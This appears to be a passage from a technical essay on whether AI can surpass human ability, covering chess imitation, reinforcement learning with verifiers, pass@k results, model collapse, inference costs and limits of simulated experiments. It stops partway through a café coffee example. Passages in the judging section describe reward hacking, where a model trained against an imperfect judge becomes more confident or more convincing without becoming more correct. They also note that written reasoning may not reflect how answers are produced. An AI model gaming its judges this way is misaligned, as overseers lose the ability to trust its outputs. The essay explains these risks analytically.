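Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, found a simple way to get a model to play better chess than its training data contained. They trained three transformers on games people had played on the website Lichess. Each had 50 million parameters, less than a thousandth of Chinchilla's size. One learned only from players rated up to 1,000, another up to 1,300 and the third up to 1,500. The models received the moves and outcome of each game as text, but not the rules, the board or the ratings. Each model then played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish at three levels of strength, and lost any game in which it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

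The results depended on the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly the software favours the model's most probable choices. If the model gives move $i$ a probability of $p_i$, then at temperature $\tau$ the software usually picks that move with probability

$$\frac{p_i^{1/\tau}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/\tau}}$$

At a temperature of 1, the software picks moves according to the model's own probabilities, and near 0 it almost always picks the most probable move. At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1,000 and up to 1,300 both reached a rating of around 1,500, although Zhang and colleagues elsewhere put the 1,000 model nearer 1,450. The model trained on players rated up to 1,500 did not surpass those players.

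A low temperature helps because players tend to agree on good moves but make different mistakes. If every player in a position finds the best move 40% of the time and plays each of three bad moves 20% of the time, a perfect imitator also finds the best move 40% of the time, but at a temperature of 0.1 it does so 99.7% of the time. Picking the most probable move amounts to a vote among the players. Zhang and colleagues proved that, in a simplified setting, a perfect imitator cannot beat the best player in its data without a change such as lowering the temperature, because its expected score is the average of the players' scores.

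The vote goes wrong when many players make the same mistake. If 60% of them make it, a model at a very low temperature will make it every time, and so do worse than the players it learned from.

A lack of varied mistakes may also explain why the third model failed to improve on its data. Zhang and colleagues found less variety in the moves of the group rated up to 1,500. They suggest that a player rated 1,000 plays like a 1,500 player who makes random errors, but that adding random errors to a 2,000 player's game would not make it resemble a 1,500 player's.

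For the model trained on the weakest players, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised its estimated chance of winning by 2.15 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions. Most of the benefit came from a small number of positions.

A rating of 1,500 is ordinary amateur play, and Zhang and colleagues say their result is not evidence that a model can devise solutions a human expert could not. The result does show that an imitator can sometimes outperform the people it imitates.

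### Combining what different authors know

Combining facts from different sources can produce an answer that no author had, which voting cannot do. One journal might report that a drug lowers a certain hormone, and another that a disease raises it, without anybody having read both. Human records must contain many such pairs, so a strong predictor trained on all of them could draw conclusions that everyone has missed. It would still be limited by what people have written down, because much practical skill is never recorded and the same records could be consistent with several different accounts of how the world works.

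Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, tested this idea with invented facts that could not have appeared in pretraining data. They had simulated experts write short texts about these facts, then trained existing language models on the texts. In one test, each of 100 experts knew only 20% of the facts and made independent errors about the rest. GPT-2 answered over 80% of the questions correctly, again through an implicit vote.

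Abreu and colleagues point out that people without expertise often share the same misconceptions, so a vote can produce the wrong answer. A model can still do well if people write mostly about what they know, because the right answer is then the most common one in the text on each subject. With enough experts who did this, GPT-2 became almost perfectly accurate even when each expert knew only 1% of the facts.

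The hardest questions required combining two facts when no single expert knew both. For example, one expert might know who taught someone and another where that teacher was born, and the model would have to say where the person's teacher was born. A model with a billion parameters recalled nearly all the single facts but answered only 34% of the combined questions, compared with 20% for simple shortcuts. When it could write out the intermediate step, it scored above 60%. Preliminary tests suggested that larger models would do little better. On this task, written reasoning helped much more than size, which supports the wider meaning of scaling more than the narrow one.

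The questions in this experiment told the model which facts to connect. Real discovery is harder because a million published findings form about 500 billion pairs, and a scientist has to guess which pairs are worth investigating. Abreu and colleagues also say their framework does not cover the discovery of new skills.

### Would millions of copies be enough?

Superintelligence might not require any single model to surpass the best human authors, if Genewein and colleagues are right that millions of fast human-level copies would be enough. Even at human speed, a million copies would do a million person-years of work in a year, five times the 200,000 person-years in Google DeepMind's example of what an ASI has to beat. Copies could also share what they learned directly, and one copy acting as a manager could talk to every worker. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that it now takes about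 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s to keep computer chips improving at the same rate. Training that many people takes years, but a company with enough computers could start 18 times as many copies within hours.

Extra workers help only with work that people can divide up. According to Amdahl's law, which dates from 1967, if a fraction $s$ of a job has to happen in sequence, then $n$ workers can finish it faster than one worker by a factor of at most

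$$S = \frac{1}{s + (1-s)/n}$$

The blog post *Why Adding More AI Agents Makes Your Team Slower* gives the example of a job in which 5% of the work must be done in sequence. Adding workers can make this job at most 20 times faster. A thousand copies of a model would already make it 19.6 times faster, so increasing the number to a million would add almost nothing. Making each copy faster would shorten a sequence of thoughts, but not of laboratory experiments.

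Identical copies also tend to make identical mistakes, so averaging their answers runs into the same limit as the chess models. If the errors of any two copies have a correlation of $\rho$, then averaging the estimates of $n$ copies is only as good as averaging

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent estimates. At a correlation of 0.1, a million copies are worth ten independent ones, and at 0.5 they are worth two. This applies to pooling opinions on one question. A million copies with a million different tasks could still do far more work than ten.

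Results from groups of AI agents fit both sides of the argument. The newsletter article *The Ensemble Age* describes 16 copies of Claude that all tried to fix the same bug in the Linux kernel and overwrote one another's fixes. According to *The Agent Org Chart Was Wrong, But So Was I*, from the same newsletter, 16 copies of Claude also produced a working compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions, and the company Cursor had 2,000 agents build a web browser in a week. But Shaw, in *Can Adding More AI Agents Reduce Performance?*, describes an experiment in which performance peaked and then fell as agents were added.

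Developers can make copies of a model specialise by training them further on different material. A commenter on the LessWrong post *we are headed into an extreme compute overhang* argued that running 1.2 million identical copies would waste predictive power that specialised ones could provide. In *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025), Epoch AI expects developers to move beyond elaborate prompts and train agents to cooperate. For now, Genewein and colleagues say, groups of AI systems often gain efficiency from working in parallel rather than from specialising, and how much a group built from one model can gain from collaboration is an open question. Such groups seem most likely to outperform a human research field where the work divides into parts that can be checked separately. If a problem needs an idea that no copy has, a million copies may fail in the same way,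 because they learned from the same human text.

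## What do reinforcement learning and longer reasoning add?

Reinforcement learning with a verifier can take a model beyond what it could learn from human text, because it rewards correct answers whether or not any person would have found them. Longer reasoning can then improve the answers the trained model gives. Both have worked best in mathematics and programming, where computers can check answers easily.

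### How a model learns from checked attempts

One widely used method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), works in four steps.

1. The model writes several attempts at the same problem, say eight.
2. A verifier gives each attempt a reward of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The algorithm measures how far each reward lies above or below the group's average.
4. It then adjusts the parameters to make every token of the above-average attempts more probable and every token of the others less probable. The adjusted model goes on to the next problem.

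The third step uses the formula

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

where $r_i$ is the reward of attempt $i$ and std is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If two of the eight attempts are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43. Each correct attempt then scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58.

Reinforcement learning doesn't require human-written solutions for the model to copy, so the skill of human authors no longer limits how good the model can get. The verifier that scores the model's answers is one limit, because training can only favour what the verifier checks. For example, a program that passes every test earns full reward even if it crashes on an input that no test covers.

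The other limit is that the model must sometimes solve a problem before it can learn from it. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out that when all eight attempts at a problem fail, every reward equals the average, so every score is zero and the model learns nothing. The model therefore learns least from the hardest problems, although they have the most to teach it. If it succeeds once in a thousand attempts, about one in 125 groups of eight will contain a success. If it succeeds once in a million, about one in 125,000 groups will.

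### What AlphaZero had that most subjects lack

AlphaZero is the best-known example of a program that became far better than people by practising. Given a position, its neural network produced a probability for each move and an estimate of who would win. Before each move, a search procedure used the network to explore hundreds of continuations, and it usually found a better move than the one the network rated highest. AlphaZero played against itself in this way, and DeepMind trained the network to predict the moves the search chose and the winner of each game. The improved network made the search better, and the cycle repeated.

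AlphaZero had the exact rules of chess and Go, so it could work out the position after any move with certainty and very little computation, and the positions in its search always matched the real game. Each game also had a clear result that no argument could change. And because AlphaZero played itself, its opponent was always about as strong as it was, so it never ran out of games that were hard but winnable.

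Few subjects offer all of this. Formal mathematics comes closest, since a proof checker applies exact rules and determines with certainty whether a proof is valid, but nothing automatically supplies problems of the right difficulty. Computers execute programs exactly, but tests capture only part of what users want. In medicine, nobody knows exact rules for how the body works, and the result of a treatment may take years to appear and depend partly on luck.

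A language model also has far more choices than a Go player, picking from tens of thousands of tokens, thousands of times per answer, while a Go player has at most 361 points to choose from at each move. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares language models with AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, which started from scratch and kept improving without an obvious upper bound. A language model that started from random tokens would almost never earn a reward, so it has to start from pretraining. But pretraining keeps its attempts close to what it learned from human text, because most attempts that stray far from it are nonsense and fail.

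### New ability or greater reliability?

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives language models new abilities or only makes them succeed more often at what they could already do occasionally. They usually test this with pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem is correct. To estimate it, they generate $n$ attempts, count the $c$ correct ones and calculate

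$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the chance that $k$ attempts picked from the $n$ are all wrong. If 2 of 10 attempts are correct, pass@1 is 20% and pass@3 is $1 - 56/120$, or 53%.

Training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@k for large $k$. Suppose a model solves each of two problems in 5% of its attempts. After training, it solves the first in 90% of its attempts and never solves the second. Its average pass@1 rises from 5% to 45%, but its average pass@100 falls from 99% to 50%.

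Yue and colleagues found this pattern across several families of models with up to 32 billion parameters, in mathematics, programming and reasoning about images. The table shows results for a model with 7 billion parameters on the competition problems used to train it and on similar problems left out of its training.

| Training steps | pass@1, practised | pass@256, practised | pass@1, new | pass@256, new |
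|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

After training, the model succeeded far more often on its first attempt, but with 256 attempts per problem it solved slightly fewer problems than it had before training. The last 300 training steps raised its first-attempt success rate (pass@1) by 16 points on the problems it had practised, but by only 3 points on new ones.

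With so many attempts, the original model might have guessed some answers, so Yue and colleagues read its reasoning on the hardest problems it had solved. For most of them, they found at least one valid solution. The pattern also held in programming, where a lucky guess would almost never pass every test. They concluded that the original model's abilities set an upper bound on the trained model's. Distillation, in which a model learns from the written reasoning of a stronger one, did increase the share of problems solved at every number of attempts.

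In *ProRL* (2025), Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia reported the opposite. They trained a small model for much longer, on more varied tasks, and took steps to stop its answers from becoming too uniform. The trained model then solved some problems that the original had failed on every attempt.

Neither result settles what a model can do in principle, because a finite test cannot distinguish a rare ability from a missing one. For example, a model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts on average will fail every attempt in a test of 256 attempts 77% of the time.

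### What the 2026 experiments add

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, examined how reinforcement learning changes a model's answers. They tested a 4-billion-parameter model on 120 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. Reinforcement learning raised pass@1 from 10.3% to 19.8% but left pass@256 at about 61%. They then generated answers with the original model, substituting the trained model's most likely token only where it differed from the original's. This changed about 4% of the tokens and recovered 90.5% of the improvement in pass@1.

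Some of these changes were surprisingly trivial. Making the original model begin with "Alright", as the trained one did, recovered 35% of the improvement. The trained model also often wrote "Wait" before checking its work, but inserting that word by a fixed rule cut accuracy to less than half the original level. Most of the gain seems to have come from making the right choice at the right point, which no simple rule reproduced.

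With 256 attempts, the hybrid solved 67.5% of the problems, clearly more than the trained model, although its lead over the original could be due to chance. The trained model's choices therefore helped with problems that it could not solve alone in 256 attempts. It probably failed on those because its answers had become too alike. The narrowing that Yue and colleagues observed may therefore be partly a side effect that better training could avoid.

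Reinforcement learning may add more to agents that use tools. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) used it to train a model to answer questions by searching a collection of documents. The hardest questions needed two searches in sequence, such as finding a film's director and then that person's nationality. With 64 attempts per question, the original model solved 77 of 100 and the model trained with reinforcement learning solved 81. A third version, trained to imitate expert searches on the same training questions, solved 73.

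Zhai and colleagues see this as an expansion of ability, but the evidence is thin. The trained model solved five questions that the original model did not, and missed one that the original solved. Six coin tosses would split at least that unevenly about 22% of the time. Their analysis also indicates that training mainly favoured strategies the original model already had. The trained model's advantage over the imitator is more convincing. It solved nine questions that the imitator did not, and missed one that the imitator solved.

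Cai and colleagues got a much larger effect by adding worked solutions from a teacher. In each of three rounds, they found problems at or just beyond the model's limit, gave the model solutions to 20 of them, and then continued with reinforcement learning. On average across five models, pass@256 rose by 9.8 percentage points, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by half a point. This shows that a few good examples can make hard problems learnable. But the solutions came from outside the model, so the method doesn't explain how a model with no better teacher could keep improving.

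Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, argues that the answer to this dispute depends on what the model can do before training. If it sometimes produces complete solutions, reinforcement learning makes them common. If it has mastered every step but hardly ever combines them, reinforcement learning may teach it the combination. Qu cites an experiment by Lifan Yuan and colleagues in which models that had learned two functions separately learned, through reinforcement learning, to apply one to the result of the other. If the model lacks some of the steps, it needs other training first. In Qu's own tests on small models, some models performed each step reliably but never produced a complete solution, so reinforcement learning had no successes to reinforce. Adding a modest number of worked examples that combined the steps fixed this.

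*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) similarly argues that training on simpler steps can produce complex solutions that the original model lacked. Improvements in each step multiply, as they did for the ten-digit answers. A model that gets each of 20 steps right 70% of the time will complete the whole solution about once in 1,250 attempts. If practice on easier problems raises that 70% to 95%, it will succeed in 36% of attempts. To its users, the model will have gained a new ability, even though it could already do each step.

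This explanation fits the evidence better than either extreme. Reinforcement learning can produce solutions that the original model would practically never have found, but only where that model already has most of the parts. To produce superintelligence, the gains would also have to compound, with each round of training bringing harder problems within reach of the next. A falling pass@256 is a bad sign for compounding because later rounds start with fewer problems on which the model can earn a reward. But the experiments used small models and much less training than the largest companies can afford, so they don't show that compounding fails in frontier models.

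### Models that set their own problems

Most human-written practice problems will eventually become too easy for a model that keeps improving. In Absolute Zero, a system that Andrew Zhao and colleagues presented in 2025, a language model creates its own problems. The model proposes a short program, and a computer runs it to find the correct result. The model then predicts the program's output from its input, finds an input that produces a given output, or reconstructs the program from example inputs and outputs.

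The model also earns rewards for proposing problems. It earns nothing for a problem it always or never solves, and otherwise earns more for harder problems. This reward scheme partly replaces the well-matched opponent that AlphaZero got by playing itself. "Zero" refers only to the absence of human-written practice problems, and the system still starts from a model pretrained on human text. The method covers only problems expressible as programs, because a computer has to run each one.

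Other systems go further. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, survey systems that build whole software environments to practise in or find tasks in live computer interfaces. They rank training methods on a ladder from L0 to L4, according to how much people still have to supply:

- At L0, people judge individual answers.
- At L1, people's judgements or reference answers go into an evaluator that developers can reuse.
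- At L2, rewards no longer depend on human evaluation and may come from running a program or from agreement among the model's own answers.
- At L3, the system also produces its own tasks or environments.
- At L4, the model, its rewards, its tasks and its environments all improve together.

Absolute Zero appears to fit L3, while Yang and colleagues describe L4 as an ideal. A higher level means that people do less of the work during training, not that the model is more capable.

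The higher levels also bring new ways to fail. A model may keep proposing variations on one kind of puzzle, which Yang and colleagues call curriculum collapse, or practise in an environment that behaves differently from the real one. Rewarding a model when its answers agree has the same weakness as the chess players' vote, because it reinforces any mistake that most of the answers share. The problem-setter and the evaluator can also adapt to each other so that scores rise but performance doesn't improve, which only tests from outside the loop can detect.

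### When a model's own output makes it worse

Training a model on its own output can also make it worse, a problem that Ilia Shumailov and colleagues called model collapse in *Nature* in 2024. When each model learns only from the previous model's text, rare material disappears first, and later models produce increasingly uniform and faulty text. If a technique appears in one of every 100,000 documents, and a model writes 100,000 documents for the next model, there is a 37% chance that none of them contains the technique and the next model cannot learn it from them. Keeping the original human text in the training data prevents this kind of loss.

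Errors build up as well, because the next model learns the previous one's mistakes. A filter can prevent this if it is accurate enough for the difficulty of the problems. Imagine a filter that accepts 95% of correct solutions and 10% of wrong ones. If the model solves a problem in 60% of its attempts, about 93% of the accepted solutions will be correct, and training on them should help. If it solves a harder problem in only 1% of its attempts, about 91% of the accepted solutions will be wrong, and training on them would mislead the model.

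Mathematics is well suited to reinforcement learning with a verifier, partly because proof checkers almost never accept a wrong proof. But this method trains a model on its own checked output, and even a perfect checker can't restore variety that the output has lost. The decline in pass@256 shows that the model can still lose rare but correct solutions.

### What longer reasoning buys and what it costs

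Using test-time compute for many separate attempts helps only if something can pick out the right one. On the 2024 AIME problems, the trained model in Zhang, Lu and colleagues' study produced at least one correct answer in 16 attempts for 40% of the problems, but its most common answer was correct for only 27%. Someone choosing without an answer key would therefore lose much of the benefit. Longer reasoning gives a single answer and lets the model build on intermediate results and correct its mistakes.

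In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord used OpenAI's published charts for o1, its first reasoning model, to compare the returns from longer reasoning and more training. On AIME problems, using a hundred times as much computation for reasoning raised accuracy from about 20% to 80%. A hundred times as much reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, raising accuracy from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much training. In a later chart covering o1 and its successor o3, accuracy rose at roughly that rate, from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in training.

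Reinforcement learning is inefficient partly because each attempt, however long, receives only a single grade, whereas in pretraining the model can learn from every token. Ord estimates that reinforcement learning provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information per unit of computation as pretraining. His educated guess is that matching the improvement from one GPT generation to the next, which took about a hundred times as much pretraining, would take about a million times as much reinforcement learning.

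Companies could afford the early increases in reinforcement learning because they were using so little of it to begin with. If reinforcement learning uses 1% as much computation as pretraining, increasing it tenfold raises the total cost of training by about 9%. Once the two are equal, another tenfold increase multiplies the total cost by 5.5. Ord wrote in November 2025 that the leading companies were close to that point, and that one or two more large increases would end the cheap growth. If Genewein and colleagues are right that the later stages of training now use at least as much computation as pretraining, that growth has already ended.

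Developers would then have to rely more on longer reasoning, which they pay for every time someone uses the model. In one of Ord's examples, a reasoning model wrote about 30 times as many tokens as its predecessor. He also thinks longer reasoning gives a model more time without making it more intelligent.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees that much of the gain from reinforcement learning comes through longer reasoning, but disputes Ord's conclusions about cost. It says the price of reaching a fixed level of ability falls roughly five- to tenfold a year. Reaching about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, took 43 million tokens in April 2025 and 5 million that December. The later model cost more per token, so the total cost fell only about threefold in those eight months. Genewein and colleagues cite a faster average decline of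 13-fold a year across several benchmarks.

Epoch AI also considers the 10,000-fold figure poorly supported. It comes from the slopes of a few points on charts that originally had no numbers on the computing axis, and it describes early methods that OpenAI had little reason to make efficient. In a smaller study that Epoch AI cites, a better training algorithm more than doubled the slope. Epoch AI adds that reinforcement learning has made it possible to do some tasks, including many of METR's, that no amount of test-time compute could achieve before.

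Both sides of the argument accept that the curve is roughly logarithmic, and this matters more than the exact ratio. Each further gain of the same size requires multiplying the computation again. Falling prices help most with abilities that already exist, while an unsolved problem is likely to need the newest and most expensive model. But a discovery has to be made only once, so a company could easily justify spending a million dollars on a single valuable proof or drug design, even though it could not spend that much on every customer's question.

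Developers can also use long reasoning to train models that need less of it. In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, Ord (2025) distinguishes computation used to serve customers from computation used for training inside the laboratory. A developer could let a model reason for a long time, keep the answers that pass a check and train the next model to reach them more directly. AlphaZero improved in the same way, by training its network to predict the moves its search had found. Whether language models can keep improving through this cycle depends on how well the check identifies good answers.

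### Scoring work that nobody can judge

Some answers are much easier to check than to find, such as the prime factors of a huge number. A proof checker can confirm a proof too long or strange for any mathematician to follow, although a person still has to check that the formal statement matches the intended claim. In such cases, people can reliably score work far beyond their own ability.

Most intellectual work has no such check. Yang and colleagues note that human judgement becomes more expensive as a model's reasoning gets longer, and that when the model works near or above expert level, people may need help from other models to find its errors. Developers can train a model to act as the judge, but its scores only approximate what they want. If the judge gives slightly higher scores to confident writing, reinforcement learning will make answers more confident whether or not they are correct.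 This is called reward hacking, and it becomes more dangerous as the trained model improves, because a stronger model can find more of the judge's weaknesses.

Reliably grading a model's final answers does not guarantee that its reasoning is sound. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) considers two ways written reasoning can fail. It may look sound but have little effect on the answer, or it may determine the answer but leave out steps a reader would need to check it. Training that rewarded only correct answers did not reliably prevent either. These failures may not matter for a sum, but people judging a new scientific argument would have to rely on the reasoning because they don't yet know the answer.

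One possible remedy is to have other models look for flaws and let people judge each objection. A doctor who could not have designed a treatment may still recognise that it ignores a known drug interaction. This works as long as people can understand the flaw once a model points it out, and nobody knows how often they could do so for work far beyond human ability.

When an answer can't be checked automatically, the score has to come from real-world results. A theory can be scored on whether it predicts a measurement, and a drug on whether it cures patients, even if nobody understands why it works. But a clinical trial may take years, while a proof checker takes seconds, so a model can practise far less. A fifty-year economic policy would provide only one result, decades too late to train on, and nobody could observe what would have happened under a different policy. On questions like that,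 reinforcement learning could make a model better at convincing its judges without making it right more often.

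## What would running an experiment inside a language model require?

A language model that could accurately simulate a clinical trial could learn from the result without waiting years for a real one. The idea that minds run simulations is older than AI. In 1943 the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik suggested that organisms carry a "small-scale model" of the world in their heads and test ideas on it before acting, according to an article in Mint. AI researchers now use the term "world model" for an internal representation that lets a system predict how a situation will change, including after an action.

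### The parts of a simulated experiment

Take a cup of hot coffee on a desk. A simulated experiment on it has seven parts.

1. Choose a question. How much warmer will the coffee be in half an hour if somebody puts a lid on it?
2. Represent the starting state. The coffee is at 90°C, the room is at 20°C and the cup is open. Without the room temperature, nobody could work out the answer.
3. Intervene. The model puts the lid on and leaves everything else alone. It also needs a run without the lid, for comparison.
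4. Step the state forward. Suppose that each minute an open cup loses 3% of its remaining excess over room temperature, and a covered one 2%. After the first minute the open cup is at 87.9°C and the covered one at 88.6°C. The model repeats this 30 times.
5. Read off the result. The open cup ends at 48°C and the covered one at 58°C, so the lid is worth ten degrees.
6. Judge whether to trust it. The rule is a reasonable approximation, but the percentages are guesses. If the lid fits badly and the covered cup loses 2.5% a minute, it ends at 53°C and the benefit is only five degrees.
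7. Update a belief. Someone who gave even odds that the covered coffee would stay above 55°C should move to 80% if such simulations are right four times in five. If they are right only 55% of the time, the odds should hardly move.

Some software agents already do something like this before they click on a web page. *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model* (2026) describes one of them in detail, WebDreamer (Gu et al., 2025). The agent considers three possible actions. For each one, a language model writes three predictions of how the page would change, and it can continue each prediction through several more imagined actions. The model then rates every imagined outcome ten times, so a single click can take 90 ratings. Each rating is 1 for success, 0.5 for being on the right track and 0 otherwise, and the agent takes the action with the best average.

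WebDreamer does well on the middle parts of the list and less well on the others. The starting state was incomplete because the original code gave the simulating model no record of what the agent had already done. The 2026 reimplementation added that record. The ratings measure how good an imagined page would be, not whether the real page would look like that. According to the paper's full title, agents gain little from the simulation when they also have a tutorial, which records what happened when somebody actually pressed the buttons.

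### Three places where the stepping can happen

A language model could do the fourth part in its activations, the numbers that each layer computes during one pass through the network. If asked about the covered cup, it would produce "58" as its next token without writing anything first. This is fast, takes little computation, and can use regularities that nobody has put into words. But people cannot follow the steps, so researchers have to search the activations for traces of the simulated state. In 2023, researchers did this with a network trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello and found the colours of the pieces. The model can also perform only a limited number of steps in one pass.

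Written reasoning allows more steps. The model can write a temperature of 87.9, then 85.9, and so on for as many minutes as the developer will pay for. People can inspect the intermediate values, and the model can go back to one that looks wrong. But all the information needed for the next step has to fit into the text. A temperature fits easily, while describing the swirling air above the cup would take an enormous amount of text. Rounding each number also introduces a small error.

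The model can also write a short program and have a computer run it. A loop of a few lines could simulate the cup over the half hour in 1.8 million steps of a thousandth of a second each, without arithmetic mistakes. The computer would calculate each step, so the simulation would no longer happen inside the model.

Programs like this can be elaborate. *Claude Opus 5 pushes prompt-to-game AI* (Kobsik, 2026) describes games that people made with a single prompt each, in which the language model wrote the scenery, controls and physics as code. Anyone can open that code and change it, whereas Google's Genie 3, which generates a moving scene frame by frame, leaves only a video. One user said of a snowboarding game that the "sliding physics feel right", which is enough for a game, but an engineer would want to know the friction. A program contains only the causes its author thought to include,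 so if the code for the coffee omits evaporation, running it repeatedly will not reveal the omission.

Scientists have used programs to run simulations for decades. A language model that writes such programs faster would be useful, but it would still be limited in biology or economics, where nobody knows the right equations. The more ambitious hope is that a model could simulate these systems internally, which might work even where nobody can write the equations down.

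### How many steps fit into one pass?

A transformer has a fixed number of layers. A longer input gives each layer more calculations to do in parallel, but the longest sequence of dependent calculations in one pass stays the same.

For the coffee this is no obstacle, because a formula replaces the 30 steps:

$$T = 20 + 70 \times 0.98^{30} \approx 58$$

Even if somebody keeps taking the lid off and putting it back, the cup's final temperature depends only on how many minutes it spends covered, and a language model can count those minutes in a single pass.

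Another puzzle is to find the final order of five different coffees on a tray after a long list of instructions, each of which rearranges the cups. Counting is not enough because the order of the instructions matters. Combining the instructions in pairs, then combining the pairs, takes fewer rounds than following them one at a time, but the number of rounds still grows with the length of the list. Theorists believe, but have not proved, that no fixed number of layers of manageable size can solve this puzzle for lists of every length.

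*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows that the benefit of written reasoning depends on how many steps the model may write relative to the length of the input.

| Written steps allowed | For an input of 1,000 tokens | What becomes possible |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Counting and similar parallel work, but not the tray puzzle at every length |
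| Logarithmic | about 10 | Little more |
| Linear | about 1,000 | Following any machine with a fixed set of states, such as the tray |
| Quadratic | about 1,000,000 | Also finding whether one-way streets connect two places |
| Any fixed power of the length | varies | Everything an ordinary computer can solve in time that grows as a fixed power of the length |

The last row covers a very wide range of simulations, but Merrill and Sabharwal note that running a large model for that many steps would probably be impractical.

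The table assumes that the numbers inside the network have limited precision, and its claims about what is impossible depend on unproved conjectures in complexity theory. Its claims about what is possible assume a slightly modified transformer with an idealised form of attention, the mechanism that lets each token draw on earlier ones. These claims show only that suitable parameters exist. Training may never find them, and a trained model with room for a thousand steps may still get the third one wrong. The table also doesn't apply to any particular short input, so a network with a hundred layers may still follow 20 rearrangements in one pass.

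The limit on a single pass is harder to escape, because it holds for every transformer that fits the assumptions, however developers train it. The main result of *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) is that replacing a model's written reasoning with filler before it answers limits its accuracy to the best that any computation of fixed depth could achieve. On a version of the tray puzzle with 60 possible arrangements, the model can then do no better than guessing once the list is long enough.

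Their experiments with small transformers, most of which had four layers, matched the theory. Models that had learned to write down each arrangement solved lists of 8 to 128 instructions, but their accuracy fell to chance when the researchers erased the writing. Models that had to answer immediately solved only short lists, though extra layers let them solve longer ones.

He and colleagues also erased the written reasoning of larger models, with up to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics problems, and accuracy fell by 52 to 82 percentage points. Nobody knows the theoretical limit for those problems, so this result shows how heavily these models relied on written reasoning, though another model might need less.

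More training data cannot give a single pass through the model enough steps to simulate a long process that has no shortcut. But developers can get around this limit by letting the model write out intermediate steps or use a computer. The number of steps therefore seems a weaker objection to simulated experiments than the reliability of each step.

### How errors build up

Suppose a simulation takes 100 steps and the model gets each one right 99% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance of getting through without any is

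$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$$

A model that is 99.9% reliable at each step has about a 90% chance of completing 100 steps without an error. Cutting the error rate tenfold lets a model complete roughly ten times as many steps with the same chance of success. A model that is 99% reliable per step has an even chance of completing 69 steps without an error, and one that is 99.9% reliable has an even chance of completing 693.

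A simulation can be useful without being perfectly accurate. If the model makes the open cup one degree too warm in the first minute, the error shrinks along with the rest of the excess heat, and after half an hour it is only 0.4 degrees. In other systems errors grow, and if one doubled at every step, an error of a thousandth of a degree would exceed one degree after ten steps. Weather behaves more like this, which is why forecasters cannot predict next year's weather through computation alone.

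One reply to this calculation is that a model can notice and correct its mistakes. If it corrects nine in ten errors without spoiling correct steps, its reliability per step rises from 99% to 99.9%, and its chance of getting all 100 steps right rises from 37% to 90%. Some errors are easy to detect using basic physics. For example, if a simulated cup warms up by itself or cools below room temperature, the simulation must be wrong, whatever the cause.

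Checking a language model's arithmetic or running the simulation again can catch slips, but not mistakes that have a common source. If the model simulates a covered cup that loses 2% of its excess heat each minute, when the true figure is 2.5%, the predicted temperature will be too high at every step, even though the arithmetic is flawless. Another run will give the same answer, so someone has to measure the temperature of a real cup to find the error.

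Errors can also cause further errors, because each prediction becomes the starting point for the next. *Context Compaction for World Models* (2026) calls this "dreaming". In its ordinary tests, a model predicts what a room in a game looks like, and the software then stores the true picture for later use. When the model dreams, the software stores the prediction instead. One method that fitted a longer history into the same memory helped an agent only when it was not dreaming, since a longer history is of little use if it is wrong.

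Dependence between errors can increase the share of simulations that finish without one. If a model handled 99 of 100 equally common kinds of problem perfectly and got every step of the other kind wrong, its average accuracy per step would be 99%, and 99% of its simulations would be free of errors. If it instead made exactly one mistake in every 100-step simulation, its average accuracy would still be 99%, but every simulation would contain an error. Accuracy per step is therefore a poor guide to the reliability of long simulations unless we also know how the errors cluster.

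Another way to reduce the build-up is to take fewer, longer steps, as people do when they decide to catch an earlier train without picturing every second of the journey. *Hierarchical World Models with Implicit Dynamics* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-level system that does this for navigation and for handling objects. The upper level proposes intermediate situations that the agent could reach, and the lower level works out the movements between them. The system performed 135% better than planning with a single level. Planning this way still requires knowing which situations can be reached from which, and for a new drug or an unfamiliar material, that may be what a scientist wants to find out.

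### Why prediction is not enough for an intervention

Suppose a café records the temperature of 200 cups of coffee when customers drink them. Customers who plan to leave with their coffee usually take a lid and drink the coffee later. A model could predict these temperatures perfectly and still be wrong about how they would change in an experiment that added or removed lids.

| | Drunk after 5 minutes | Drunk after 30 minutes | Average |
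|---|---|---|---|
| With a lid | 10 cups at 83°C | 90 cups at 58°C | 60.5°C |
| Without a lid | 90 cups at 80°C | 10 cups at 48°C | 76.8°C |

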